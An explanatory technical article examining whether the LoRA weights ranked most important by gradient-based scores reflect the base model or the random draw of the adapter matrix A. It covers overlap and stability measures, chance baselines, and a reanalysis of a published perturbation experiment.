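# Testing whether the weights ranked most important in fine-tuning reflect the base model or the random initialisation

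## Fine-tuning, importance scores and where randomness enters

Fine-tuning takes a base model, a neural network already trained on a large body of general data, and trains it further for something narrower, such as school mathematics or medical questions. This training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of weights, and many researchers suspect that a given task needs only a small fraction of them. To look for that fraction, researchers commonly give every weight an importance score, an estimate of how much it would help to train that weight, and select the highest-scoring weights.

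Researchers who rank weights by importance and keep the top ones often describe the selection as a property of the base model. But the scores can also depend on random numbers the experimenter drew. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) ranked weights this way and, after perturbing one of their random matrices, concluded that the ranking reflects the base model. Whether such a conclusion holds depends on what the scores are computed from.

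### LoRA and its random start

A network layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. If the gradient is positive, lowering the weight slightly would lower the loss. If it is near zero, a small change would have almost no effect. Each training step computes the gradients on a few examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss.

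Full fine-tuning moves every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves W alone and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

y = Wx + BAx.

If W has h rows and d columns, B has h rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 8 or 32. When W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536.

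In standard LoRA, B starts at zero and A starts at random values. Their product BA is therefore zero, so the network with its new adapter initially behaves exactly as the base model did. The two matrices cannot both start at zero, because both gradients would then be zero and neither matrix would ever change. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) describes this starting point as a saddle point.

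Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library draws the random initial values from a Kaiming-uniform distribution by default, while Sehanobish and Lovering draw each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/d. Neither draw depends on W, the task or the data.

The starting matrices don't have to be random. PiSSA builds them from the leading singular vectors of W, the directions in which W acts most strongly, and so ties them to the base model. But when A stays fixed during training, a random start seems to work better. *LoRA-FA* (2023) reports scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, of 75.6 per cent for a random A and 70.2 per cent for a PiSSA-style A on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

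Sehanobish and Lovering freeze A and train only B. Studies differ on whether freezing A lowers performance. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, cite earlier observations that it doesn't. Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, study training spread over many separate machines. They argue that freezing A at its initial value lowers accuracy, and they draw a new A in every round of training. Freezing A makes it easier to study where the scores come from, because a single random matrix stays in place throughout training.

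### Why only B can have a score at the start

Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's whole effective matrix, W + BA. It has the same shape as W. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the two thin matrices:

gradient for B = G Aᵀ  
gradient for A = Bᵀ G

(Malekmohammadi and colleagues derive the same expressions with an extra constant, the adapter's scaling factor.) The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so while B is zero, every entry of that gradient is zero, whatever the data or base model. The layer's formula also shows this, because when B is zero, BAx is zero for any A, and changing A cannot change the output. All entries of A would therefore tie in a gradient-based ranking at this point.

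Sehanobish and Lovering tested whether the practical consequence holds by placing a fixed number of trainable entries either in B alone or across both matrices. With 1,600 entries on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights, training B alone reached 61.2 per cent on GSM8K. Splitting the entries between the two matrices reached only 9.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 9.5 per cent before fine-tuning.

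The gradient for B is not zero, and its form matters for everything that follows. Written out for the entry in row i and column j, it is

Σₘ Gᵢₘ Aⱼₘ,

the inner product of row i of G with row j of A. Row i of B holds all the entries that feed one output neuron of the layer. Column j of B is paired with one row of A. Since BA is zero at the start, G is exactly the gradient that the base model would have at W, and it comes from the base model, the data and the loss. A comes from a random number generator. Each entry's gradient is a product of the two.

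An invented example shows how much the second factor can matter. Suppose row i of G is (2, −1). If the random draw makes row j of A (0.5, 1), the gradient of the entry is 1 − 1 = 0, and the entry looks useless. If the draw makes that row (1, −0.5) instead, the gradient is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, even though the base model, the data and the loss are the same.

In a real layer, the rows are thousands of numbers long and the effect is less stark for any one entry, but A still passes on only a small part of G. *LoRA-FA* shows that a random r-dimensional subspace of an m-dimensional space captures, on average, r/m of the squared length of any gradient. With a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs, that is about 0.2 per cent. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that when A stays frozen, the same compression applies to the full gradient at every step, so training cannot move the weights in a direction that the initial random draw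 of A missed.

### Two scores and the selected set

Before any training, Sehanobish and Lovering compute two scores from the gradients of B. They run N examples through the model one at a time, with B at zero, and record the gradient g of every entry of B on each example.

The absolute mean gradient, which they write Ŝ, averages the N gradients of an entry and drops the sign of the result:

Ŝ = | (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N |

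The mean squared gradient, F̂, squares them first:

F̂ = (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²) / N

The second score estimates the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive the loss is to each weight. As the number of examples grows, it approaches the squared mean gradient plus the gradient's variance, whereas Ŝ depends only on the size of the mean.

Ŝ and F̂ differ on an entry whose gradient changes sign from one example to the next. Suppose an entry has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four examples, which give it an Ŝ of 0 and an F̂ of 9. Another entry has a steady gradient of 1, so both its scores are 1. Ŝ ranks the steady entry higher, and F̂ ranks the fluctuating one higher. The argument for Ŝ is that a weight will not move far in training if half the examples push it up and the other half push it down. The argument for F̂ is that the loss responds strongly to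 such a weight on individual examples, which an average over all of them hides.

Both are estimates from the slope at a single point. They measure the effect of a very small change to one entry while every other entry of B is still zero, and don't account for how entries interact once training has changed many of them.

The selected set consists of the k entries with the highest scores. Sehanobish and Lovering rank all layers together, so a layer with large gradients can fill most of the set while another layer has no entries in it. In the tests of their procedure, k is 10,000, out of roughly 20 million entries of B in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, or about one in two thousand. Only these entries are then trained, and the rest of B stays at zero. Sehanobish and Lovering call the set a "circuit", a word that in interpretability research usually means a part of the network that carries out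 a particular computation. They state that they use it more loosely, for a set of entries that contribute most to efficient learning, and that the set need not be unique, minimal or complete.

### The draw, the scoring sample and the training run

Randomness can affect such a ranking at three points, and a claim about the base model must hold despite each one that applies to it.

One source of randomness is the draw of the initial values. In LoRA this is the draw of A, which affects the scores even before any training and with unlimited data. Full fine-tuning has no A, but it often adds other random weights. To turn a model such as BERT, a text encoder from 2018, into a classifier, researchers attach a new output layer with random weights, usually called a head. The gradients of all the layers below are computed through the head, so they also depend on its random values. Full fine-tuning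 of a language model that still predicts text with its existing output layer adds no new weights, so the draw has no effect there.

Another source of randomness is the sample of data used for scoring. Fifty examples give only an estimate of the mean gradient, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. An entry whose gradient is typically 3 in size but averages to zero over the whole dataset will still show a mean of around 0.4 on a sample of fifty. Sehanobish and Lovering compared small samples with a reference set scored on 100 examples. With 10 examples, the top 10,000 entries by Ŝ shared between 92 and 97 per cent of their members with the reference set, depending on the size of the model. With 50 examples, the share was 98 to 99 per cent. Some of that agreement would be automatic if the smaller samples were drawn from the larger one, so their comparison of independent samples is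 better evidence. There, the sets shared 95 per cent of their members. They attribute the stability to the shape of the distribution, since the top entries score 100 to 1,000 times as high as the median entry and a modest error does not remove them from the top set. Data sampling is therefore a minor source of variation in their setting. Scoring more examples with the same A does not remove the effect of A, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a quantity that depends on A.

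The last source of randomness is the training run. A run shuffles its data and takes them in small batches, and a reinforcement-learning run also samples the model's own answers, so two runs from identical starting weights end with different weights. How much this noise matters depends on the kind of training. Sehanobish and Lovering compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, with GRPO, which has the model produce several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to its group. They computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of different steps, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On competition mathematics problems, it was between 0.61 and 0.85 for SFT across three Qwen2.5 models, and between −0.03 and 0.04 for GRPO. Successive GRPO steps were therefore nearly unrelated, and most of their effect cancelled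 out. The largest model was an exception on GSM8K, where its similarity under GRPO was 0.41. This noise affects any score that uses the change in a weight over a run, but not Ŝ and F̂, which are computed before the run starts.

A single random seed often controls the initial values, the choice of data and the shuffling. If the sets of top-ranked weights differ across runs with five seeds, an experimenter can't tell which of these sources caused the difference without varying one and holding the others fixed.

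Even with all three under control, a score depends on more than the base model, because G depends on the examples and the loss. When Sehanobish and Lovering scored the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder problems, the two sets of 10,000 entries shared 29.6 per cent of their members. Two random sets would share far fewer, but most of each set was still specific to its dataset. The loss is also a choice, and they use the supervised loss for all their scores, even for models that they later train with GRPO. A ranking can therefore reflect the base model only in combination with a particular task and loss, and the open question is how much of it reflects the draw of A instead.

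### Methods that depend on the ranking

Several methods for training one model on many tasks treat the top-ranked weights as the ones that encode a task. In *TRACE*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) address catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on tasks one after another. For each task, they run a short probe, one pass through the task's data, and score every parameter by an equal mix of how far it moved and its Fisher information. They then train only the top few per cent of parameters on that task and freeze the rest. They also use the ranking from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to guide the training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and take the good result as a sign that the ranking reflects something about the task rather than a quirk of one network.

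Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, rank weights by how much they change during a similar probe. For each task, they copy the top 1 per cent from that task's fine-tuned model into a merged model, and freeze those weights in later training so that other tasks cannot overwrite them. They rank by change rather than by gradient because gradient magnitudes can be "noisy and transient". This is partly right, since a change adds up many gradients and some of the noise averages out, but the sum still comes from one run with one order of the data.

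Neither method needs a random LoRA matrix, so the draw of A cannot affect which weights they rank highest, but the scoring sample and the training run could. If a second probe with reshuffled data put different weights at the top, Wang and colleagues would protect a different set after each probe, with no reason to prefer either. Their benchmark results cannot rule this out. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, their method scored 53.5 on GSM8K, against 48.2 for ordinary training on all tasks together, but a gain like this could occur whether there is one right set of weights or many interchangeable sets.

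## Measuring overlap and the level that chance would give

An experimenter can test how far a ranking depends on the draw of A by scoring the same base model twice, with different values of A, and comparing the selected sets of weights. The comparison needs a measure of how similar the sets are and a baseline for chance overlap, because even two sets chosen at random will usually share a few weights.

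### Overlap and the Jaccard index

If two sets contain k weights each and have r weights in common, their overlap is

o = r / k

Two sets of 10,000 weights with 9,000 in common therefore have an overlap of 90 per cent. When the sets differ in size, dividing r by each size gives two overlaps. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports both for the weights that had changed in value by the end of different reinforcement-learning runs. These sets can differ in size because the number of weights that change is not fixed in advance. Two runs with different random seeds each changed about 36.7 per cent of the weights, and the two overlaps were 60.5 and 60.6 per cent.

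The Jaccard index, J, divides r by the number of weights that appear in at least one of the sets. For sets of equal size that number is 2k − r, which gives a simple conversion:

J = o / (2 − o)  
o = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 90 per cent corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.82, and an overlap of 30 per cent to one of 0.18. Both measures rank pairs of equal-sized sets in the same order, so neither adds information to the other. But anyone who reads a Jaccard index as an overlap will think the sets are less alike than they are. This mistake is easy to make because papers use the word "overlap" for both. Sehanobish and Lovering use it for the shared fraction of a selected set and, in the same paper, for a Jaccard index over a model's 25 most likely next tokens.

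Statisticians met this problem earlier in feature selection, the choice of a few useful input variables for a predictive model. They call a selection method stable if it picks nearly the same variables when the data change slightly. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of stability in the literature. These include the Dice index, the Ochiai index and the "percentage of overlapping genes" from genetics, which all reduce to o when all sets have the same size.

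### Near misses and rank correlation

Overlap depends only on which side of the cut-off a weight falls. If the top 10,000 weights are selected, a weight that drops from rank 9,999 to rank 10,001 counts as lost, and so does one that drops to rank 20 million. Small drops across the cut-off are common when many weights near it have similar scores.

Computing the overlap at several values of k helps to tell the two cases apart. If the top 10,000 weights of one ranking are nearly all among the top 20,000 of the other, most of the weights missing from the other's top 10,000 were near misses. An overlap measure can also give partial credit for substitutes. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that do this when two sets contain different but similar features. It found that, across all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven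 features, the adjusted measures gave very different assessments from the plain one. In a LoRA adapter, one could treat two entries in the same row of B as partial substitutes, since they feed the same output neuron.

Rank correlation avoids the cut-off. Spearman's rho compares the positions of all N weights in two rankings and equals 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that rho is the natural measure of stability when several rankings are combined by averaging each feature's rank.

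Rank correlation (rho) works much less well for finding a few thousand important weights among millions, because the unimportant weights largely determine its value. For example, B has N = 20.6 million entries in the adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a second ranking swaps each of the top k = 10,000 entries with a random entry from the rest, the two top-10,000 sets share almost no entries, yet rho is still about 1 − 4k/N, or 0.998. If the top 10,000 entries instead keep their places and all the others are put in random order, the overlap is 100 per cent and rho is below 0.002. Both values of rho are calculated from its definition. A rank correlation over all weights, whether high or low, is therefore no evidence of whether the selected set is stable.

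A measure based on the gradients themselves would weight the entries by how much they matter. Sehanobish and Lovering calculate what share of the total squared gradient a set of entries captures. The top 0.05 per cent of entries capture about 8 to 15 per cent of it, while a random set of that size would capture 0.05 per cent on average. To compare two draws of A, an experimenter could take the set selected under the first draw and measure its share under the second. If it captured 9 per cent where the best possible set captured 12, it would retain three quarters of the achievable share, even if the two sets had only half their members in common. Including entries that narrowly missed selection under the second draw would lower the share only slightly. Unlike overlap, this measure shows whether the old set would still be useful, and two sets with few members in common could both be useful.

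### Deriving the chance level

Suppose two sets of k weights come from N weights entirely at random. Fix the first set. Each weight in the second set then has a probability of k/N of being in the first, so the expected number in common is k × k/N = k²/N. Dividing by k gives the expected overlap:

c = k / N

Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007) derives the same expected number from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Two random sets of 10,000 entries out of 20.6 million share 4.9 entries on average, or 0.049 per cent of each set. The standard deviation is about 2.2, and only about one pair in 20,000 would share more than 15 entries.

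The chance level can be higher. It was 36.7 per cent for the two runs that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, because each run changed that share of all weights. Their overlap of about 60 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with an overlap of 60 per cent between two small sets.

Kuncheva's index adjusts for this. It takes the number in common beyond what chance would give and divides it by the largest possible excess. In terms of overlap, the result is the corrected overlap:

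corrected overlap = (o − c) / (1 − c)

The corrected overlap equals 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones, whatever the values of k and N. In Kuncheva's worked example, two selection runs on ten features agree on two of their top three. The overlap is 67 per cent, but chance would give 30 per cent, so the corrected overlap is 0.52. For Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, the same formula lowers the overlap from 60.5 per cent to about 38 per cent. The corrected overlap is also the Pearson correlation between two lists of zeros and ones that mark which weights each set contains. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, found that Pearson's correlation has all the properties they thought a stability measure should have.

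Some papers instead report the overlap divided by the chance level. This ratio is hard to compare across studies with different N or k because its maximum is N/k. With 20.6 million entries, two identical sets of 10,000 have a ratio of 2,060, while two identical sets of 500,000 have a ratio of only about 41.

### Fleiss' kappa for several runs

With more than two runs, Kuncheva averages the corrected overlap over every pair of runs. Nogueira and colleagues reach the same number by another route. They treat each run as a rater who labels every weight "selected" or "not selected". For each weight, they compute the variance of its labels across the runs, which is zero if the runs all agree. One minus the average variance, divided by the variance expected from random selection, is their stability measure:

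stability = 1 − (average variance) / (c(1 − c))

They prove that this is Fleiss' kappa for two labels, a long-established measure of agreement among raters. If every run selects the same number of weights, it also equals Kuncheva's average.

Kappa is much stricter than the percentage of labels on which raters agree. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports 91.6 per cent agreement in ratings of whether research studies had an available data repository, but a kappa of only 0.36. Raters can reach high agreement by chance when nearly all cases have the same answer. Selected sets are an extreme case, since two random sets of 10,000 entries give the same label, selected or not, to 99.9 per cent of 20.6 million entries.

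Because kappa is an average, it doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. Suppose five runs each select 30 weights, and every pair of runs has nine in common. All five runs may select the same nine weights, with the other 21 in each set unique to that run. Or 60 weights may each be selected by two runs and ten by three runs, so that no weight is selected by more than three. Every pair overlaps by 30 per cent in both cases, and kappa is the same, but only the first case has weights that every run selected. Counting how many runs selected each weight would distinguish the two cases.

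Nogueira and colleagues also adopt a scale that Fleiss and co-authors proposed for kappa, on which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) removed BERT's least important attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, and compared the surviving heads across five random seeds. It reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.32, which are poor on this scale for every task. The labels are only a convention. Among millions of weights, a kappa of 0.3 can be far above the range expected by chance and still mean that the runs disagree about most of the selected set. A kappa from a handful of runs is an estimate, and Nogueira and colleagues provide confidence intervals for it.

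### Chance within the same modules and layers

k/N is the level that chance would give if every weight in the network were equally likely to enter the set. But most of the weights with high importance scores are in layers with large gradients. Two sets concentrated in the same small part of the network will share many weights even if the weights within that part are chosen at random.

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 weights divided equally among ten layers, two sets of 50 weights drawn at random from the whole network would have an expected overlap of 5 per cent. If both sets were drawn at random from the first layer, the expected overlap would be 50 per cent, because each set would contain half of that layer. A researcher who compared this 50 per cent with the 5 per cent expected across the whole network would report ten times the chance level, even though the weights were chosen at random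 within the layer.

The appropriate baseline fixes how many entries each set has in each part of the network and randomises only which entries they are. If both sets contain kₚ of the nₚ entries in a part, they will share kₚ²/nₚ entries on average. Summing this over all parts and dividing by k, the total number of entries in each set, gives the matched chance level.

The adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, show how large the difference can be. Sehanobish and Lovering adapt seven weight matrices, or modules, in each layer. Four belong to the attention mechanism, including V, which computes the information that passes between words, and O, which writes the result back. Gate is one of the other three. On average, 53.9 per cent of the top 10,000 entries by Ŝ were in V, 29.5 per cent in O and 8.3 per cent in Gate. Layers 0 to 4 contained an average of 98.9 per cent of the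 10,000. These shares were similar for different draws of A.

V has only 512 of the 49,664 output neurons in each of the model's 28 layers, counted across all seven modules. At rank 32, B has 44.5 million entries across all modules and layers. This matches the total that Sehanobish and Lovering list, so they must have used rank 32 for their count. The values in the table below are calculated from these figures and do not appear in their results. The calculation treats all selected entries as if they were spread evenly over the first five layers.

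| Module, layers 0 to 4 | Entries of B | Selected in each set | Expected in common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V | 81,920 | 5,390 | 355 |
| O | 573,440 | 2,950 | 15 |
| Gate | 3,031,040 | 830 | 0.2 |

The remaining 8 per cent of the entries would add fewer than ten shared entries. Two sets would therefore have about 370 entries in common, a matched chance level of 3.7 per cent. Using Sehanobish and Lovering's rounded figure for V's share of all entries, 0.9 per cent, gives 4.2 per cent instead. Both results are roughly 4 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent for a uniform draw from 44.5 million entries. Almost all of the difference comes from V, because each set contains about one in fifteen of its entries.

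For these module shares, the matched level is lowest when the selected entries are spread evenly across the five layers. If they were all in two of the layers, it would be about 9 per cent. Calculating it exactly requires the number of selected entries in each module of each layer, which anyone with the two sets can count.

Matching makes little difference when the selected weights are spread evenly over the network. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every layer and matrix, except the layer-normalisation weights, which hardly changed. Their uniform baseline of 36.7 per cent is therefore already close to a matched baseline.

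*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses the same idea to test the function of selected components. It compares the damage from removing attention heads selected by its method with the damage from removing the same number of random heads in each layer. When the random control was repeated with eight more seeds, the result varied by only about one percentage point for OLMo 1B but depended heavily on the seed for Pythia 1B. The paper recommends at least five seeds wherever a random control has a large or unexpected effect. The formula gives the exact expected overlap between random sets without simulation, but repeated matched draws would show how far the overlap varies around that value.

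The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. The uniform level is a fair comparison for the claim that the base model favours V in the early layers, because that preference is part of the claim. For the claim that the base model determines which individual entries matter, only overlap above the matched level counts, because the matched level already accounts for agreement on modules and layers. Matching can also be done within single rows of B, which would test whether two sets agree on particular entries or only on the output neurons those entries feed.

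### Overlap across three mathematics datasets

Sehanobish and Lovering compared the sets they obtained for Qwen2.5-1.5B on three collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath. The last column of the table is the overlap between GSM8K and MATH divided by the uniform chance level.

| k | GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K and NuminaMath | MATH and NuminaMath | Uniform chance | Ratio to chance |
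|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 16.7% | 0.005% | about 4,300 |
| 5,000 | 29.7% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 0.024% | about 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 29.6% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 0.049% | about 610 |
| 50,000 | 29.5% | 30.9% | 32.1% | 0.24% | about 120 |
| 500,000 | 35.6% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 2.4% | about 15 |

The overlap is close to 30 per cent at k = 10,000 for all three pairs. The paper's main text gives a ratio of 12 times above chance for an overlap of about 30 per cent, but this ratio uses the 2.4 per cent chance level for sets of 500,000 entries. At k = 10,000, the uniform chance level is 0.049 per cent, so the overlap is about 610 times chance. This agrees with the figure of "hundreds of times above chance" in the paper's appendix.

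The larger ratio isn't a better guide, because it uses the uniform level. The comparison across datasets doesn't give the module and layer shares needed to calculate a matched level for this model. As a rough guide, if the sets for GSM8K and MATH had the same module shares as the corresponding sets for Qwen2.5-7B, again spread evenly over the first five layers, the matched level in the smaller model would be about 3 per cent. The overlap would then be about ten times chance instead of 610. The corrected overlap would change far less, from 29.6 to about 27 per cent, so most of the agreement between datasets would remain after allowing for modules and layers.

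Sehanobish and Lovering take the overlap as a sign of a stable set of weights that serves mathematical tasks in general rather than one dataset. The agreement is real, but about 70 per cent of each set is not shared, far more than the roughly 5 per cent that sampling noise explains.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the random draw of A. Changing the dataset changes G, the gradient for the layer's full matrix, but need not change A. If all three scorings used the same A, an entry could rank highly on every dataset partly because its row of A lined up by chance with gradients the datasets have in common. A different draw could then give the same 30 per cent agreement across datasets, but with few of the same entries.

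## The experiment that perturbs the random LoRA matrix

To test directly whether the selected set depends on A, researchers can change A and keep the base model, the examples and the loss fixed. Sehanobish and Lovering ran a version of this test on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Their claim that the selected set reflects the base model relies on the result.

### Scoring the same model twice

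They start from a random A, leave B at zero, run 50 examples from GSM8K through the model and list the top 10,000 entries of B by Ŝ, the absolute mean gradient. They then add noise to A and repeat the scoring. The new matrix is

A′ = A + ε ‖A‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is a matrix of the same shape as A with independent standard normal entries, and ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying Δ by ε‖A‖/‖Δ‖ gives the noise a norm of exactly ε times that of A. Finally, they count how many entries appear in both sets of 10,000. The test involves no training.

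Most layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model take 1,536 inputs, which gives the entries of A a typical size of about 0.036. An ε of 0.1 therefore moves a typical entry by about 0.0036, and an ε of 1 moves it by about its own size. At ε = 2 the noise is twice as large as A, but A still contributes about a fifth of the squared norm of A′, so A′ is not an independent random draw.

The table shows the overlap between the two sets. The last row comes from a separate test in which A stayed the same and only the number of examples changed.

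| Change between the two scorings | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, ε = 0.01 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| A, ε = 0.05 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| A, ε = 0.1 | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| A, ε = 0.25 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| A, ε = 0.5 | 63.3% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| A, ε = 1 | 42.3% | 53.8% | 49.0% |
| A, ε = 2 | 27.3% | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| 50 examples against 100 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 99.1% |

Between 630 and 760 of the 10,000 entries dropped out of the set at ε = 0.1, and between 4,620 and 5,770 dropped out at ε = 1. The three models stayed within two percentage points of one another up to ε = 0.25 and then diverged, with the smallest model losing entries fastest. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 3-billion-parameter model kept more entries than the 7-billion-parameter model at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Sehanobish and Lovering give a single figure for each model and noise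 level and don't report how much it varies over repeated draws of Δ, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

All of these overlaps are far above chance. Two sets of 10,000 entries chosen uniformly at random would overlap by between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, depending on the model. For the largest model, a rough estimate of chance that accounts for the modules and layers the sets favour is 4 per cent, which is still only about a tenth of that model's lowest overlap.

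### Comparison with a new sample of data

The effect of changing the data sample gives a scale for judging these losses. The overlap between the sets from 50 and 100 examples was almost as high by F̂, the mean squared gradient, at 97.0 to 98.8 per cent. The smallest model gave similar results on MATH, where the overlap by Ŝ rose from 94.0 per cent with 10 examples to 97.8 per cent with 50. Sets from independent samples overlapped by 95 per cent, and models trained on those sets reached about the same accuracy, 60.0 per cent with a spread of 1.5 points.

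Sehanobish and Lovering don't state whether they reused the same 50 examples after perturbing A, but the overlaps at ε = 0.01 suggest they did. Independent samples would have limited the overlap to about 95 per cent even with an identical A, but the observed overlaps were about 99 per cent. The drops in overlap in the table therefore come almost entirely from the change in A.

Replacing every example removed about 5 per cent of the set. Changing A by a twentieth of its size removed 3 to 4 per cent, and changing it by a tenth removed 6 to 8 per cent. The ranking is thus more sensitive to changing A by a tenth than to replacing all the data.

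### Two conclusions in one paper

Sehanobish and Lovering draw two conclusions about A that are hard to reconcile. In the appendix on the perturbation test, they conclude from the overlap of more than 92 per cent at ε ≤ 0.1 that the circuit, their name for the selected set, "reflects the base model's structure rather than the random A initialization". In the main text, they write that the exact entries are "sensitive to A initialization", but that the selected modules and layers stay constant across random seeds.

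A circuit is a set of individual entries, so in the appendix Sehanobish and Lovering are denying that the draw of A determines the set, while in the main text they say that the draw affects which entries are in it. The two statements would be compatible if "structure" in the appendix meant modules and layers, but the perturbation test counted individual entries and did not measure how they were spread over modules or layers. The evidence for stable modules and layers comes from a different comparison, in which they scored the models with fresh draws of A.

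At larger ε, the order of the entries changes mainly because the rows of A point in new directions, as the formula for the gradient shows. A reason given in the appendix for the losses is that A scales the gradient signal that reaches B, but scaling alone can't reorder the entries. If every A in the network became three times as large, every entry's Ŝ would triple and the top 10,000 would stay the same. Differences in length between the rows of A can't explain much either, because rows of 1,536 independent normal numbers differ in length by only about 2 per cent.

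### Row factors and column factors

While B is zero, its gradient on any example is GAᵀ, which *FLORA* (Hao, Cao and Mou, 2024) describes as a compression of the full gradient G. A is the same for every example, so averaging the gradients for B over 50 examples gives the same result as averaging G first and then multiplying by Aᵀ. If G now stands for that average, the score of the entry of B in row i and column j is the absolute value of the inner product of row i of G and row j of A.

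A new sample of data changes G slightly but does not change A, so the rankings from two samples can agree on 95 per cent of the entries even if they depend heavily on A.

The effect of A is easiest to see when G has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row v. Row i of G is then uᵢv for some number uᵢ, and the gradient of an entry of B becomes

uᵢ × (v · aⱼ)

where aⱼ is row j of A and the dot stands for the inner product. The first number, uᵢ, is a row factor. It is the same for every entry in row i of B and depends on the base model, the data and the loss. The second, v · aⱼ, is a column factor, which every entry in column j shares. The entry's score is the product of the two with the sign removed.

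The column factor also contains v, which comes from the base model and the data. But the rows of A are random and have no preferred direction, so each row is equally likely to line up with v. The base model can therefore make all the column factors of a layer larger or smaller, but it doesn't affect which column has the largest one.

An invented example illustrates the effect on the selected set. The matrix B has three rows and two columns, with row factors of 10, 3 and 1, and the original A gives column factors of 0.5 and −2. A small perturbation of A changes the column factors to 0.55 and −1.95, while a fresh draw of A gives 1.5 and 0.4. The table lists the six scores in each case, with the top two in bold.

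| Entry of B | Original A | Perturbed A | Fresh A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Row 1, column 1 | 5 | 5.5 | **15** |
| Row 1, column 2 | **20** | **19.5** | 4 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | **4.5** |
| Row 2, column 2 | **6** | **5.85** | 1.2 |
| Row 3, column 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Row 3, column 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.4 |

Under the original A, the top two entries are in rows 1 and 2 of column 2. They remain the top two after the perturbation. Under the fresh draw, column 1 has the larger factor, so the top two entries are in rows 1 and 2 of column 1 instead. Comparing the original and fresh draws by entry would therefore give an overlap of zero, while comparing them by row would give perfect agreement.

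Noise in A changes the column factors proportionally, and the change in this example is small, equivalent to an ε of about 0.03. Both entries stay in the top two because the second column factor is still more than 10/3 times the first in absolute value. If the ratio fell below 10/3, the entry in row 1, column 1 would replace the one in row 2, column 2.

Although the base model fixes the row factors, a different draw can also change which rows reach the top k. With column factors of 1.2 and 0.9, the two highest scores are 12 and 9, both in row 1, so row 2 drops out.

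### How close real gradients come to rank one

Hao and colleagues show that for a single input vector, the gradient for W is a rank-one matrix, the product of the error at the layer's output and the input. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) supplies one input vector. The GSM8K examples in the scoring step contain about 200 tokens on average, so the G from 50 examples combines roughly 10,000 rank-one matrices and could in principle have a high rank.

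In practice, a few directions seem to dominate each gradient. In *AGZO*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They computed the singular values of several layers' gradients. These values measure how much of a matrix lies along each of its independent directions, and they fell rapidly. When the researchers projected the gradients onto ten or more of the main directions of the layer's inputs, the result was nearly identical to the full gradient in most layers.

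*DiaBlo* (2025) reports similar evidence for a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had been trained on GSM8K. In a randomly chosen layer, the inputs and the output errors both had low rank. G is the product of the input and output-error matrices, so its rank can't exceed that of either. Neither study examined a Qwen2.5 base model before fine-tuning. Together they make a low-rank G plausible in the perturbation test, but they don't show that it has rank one.

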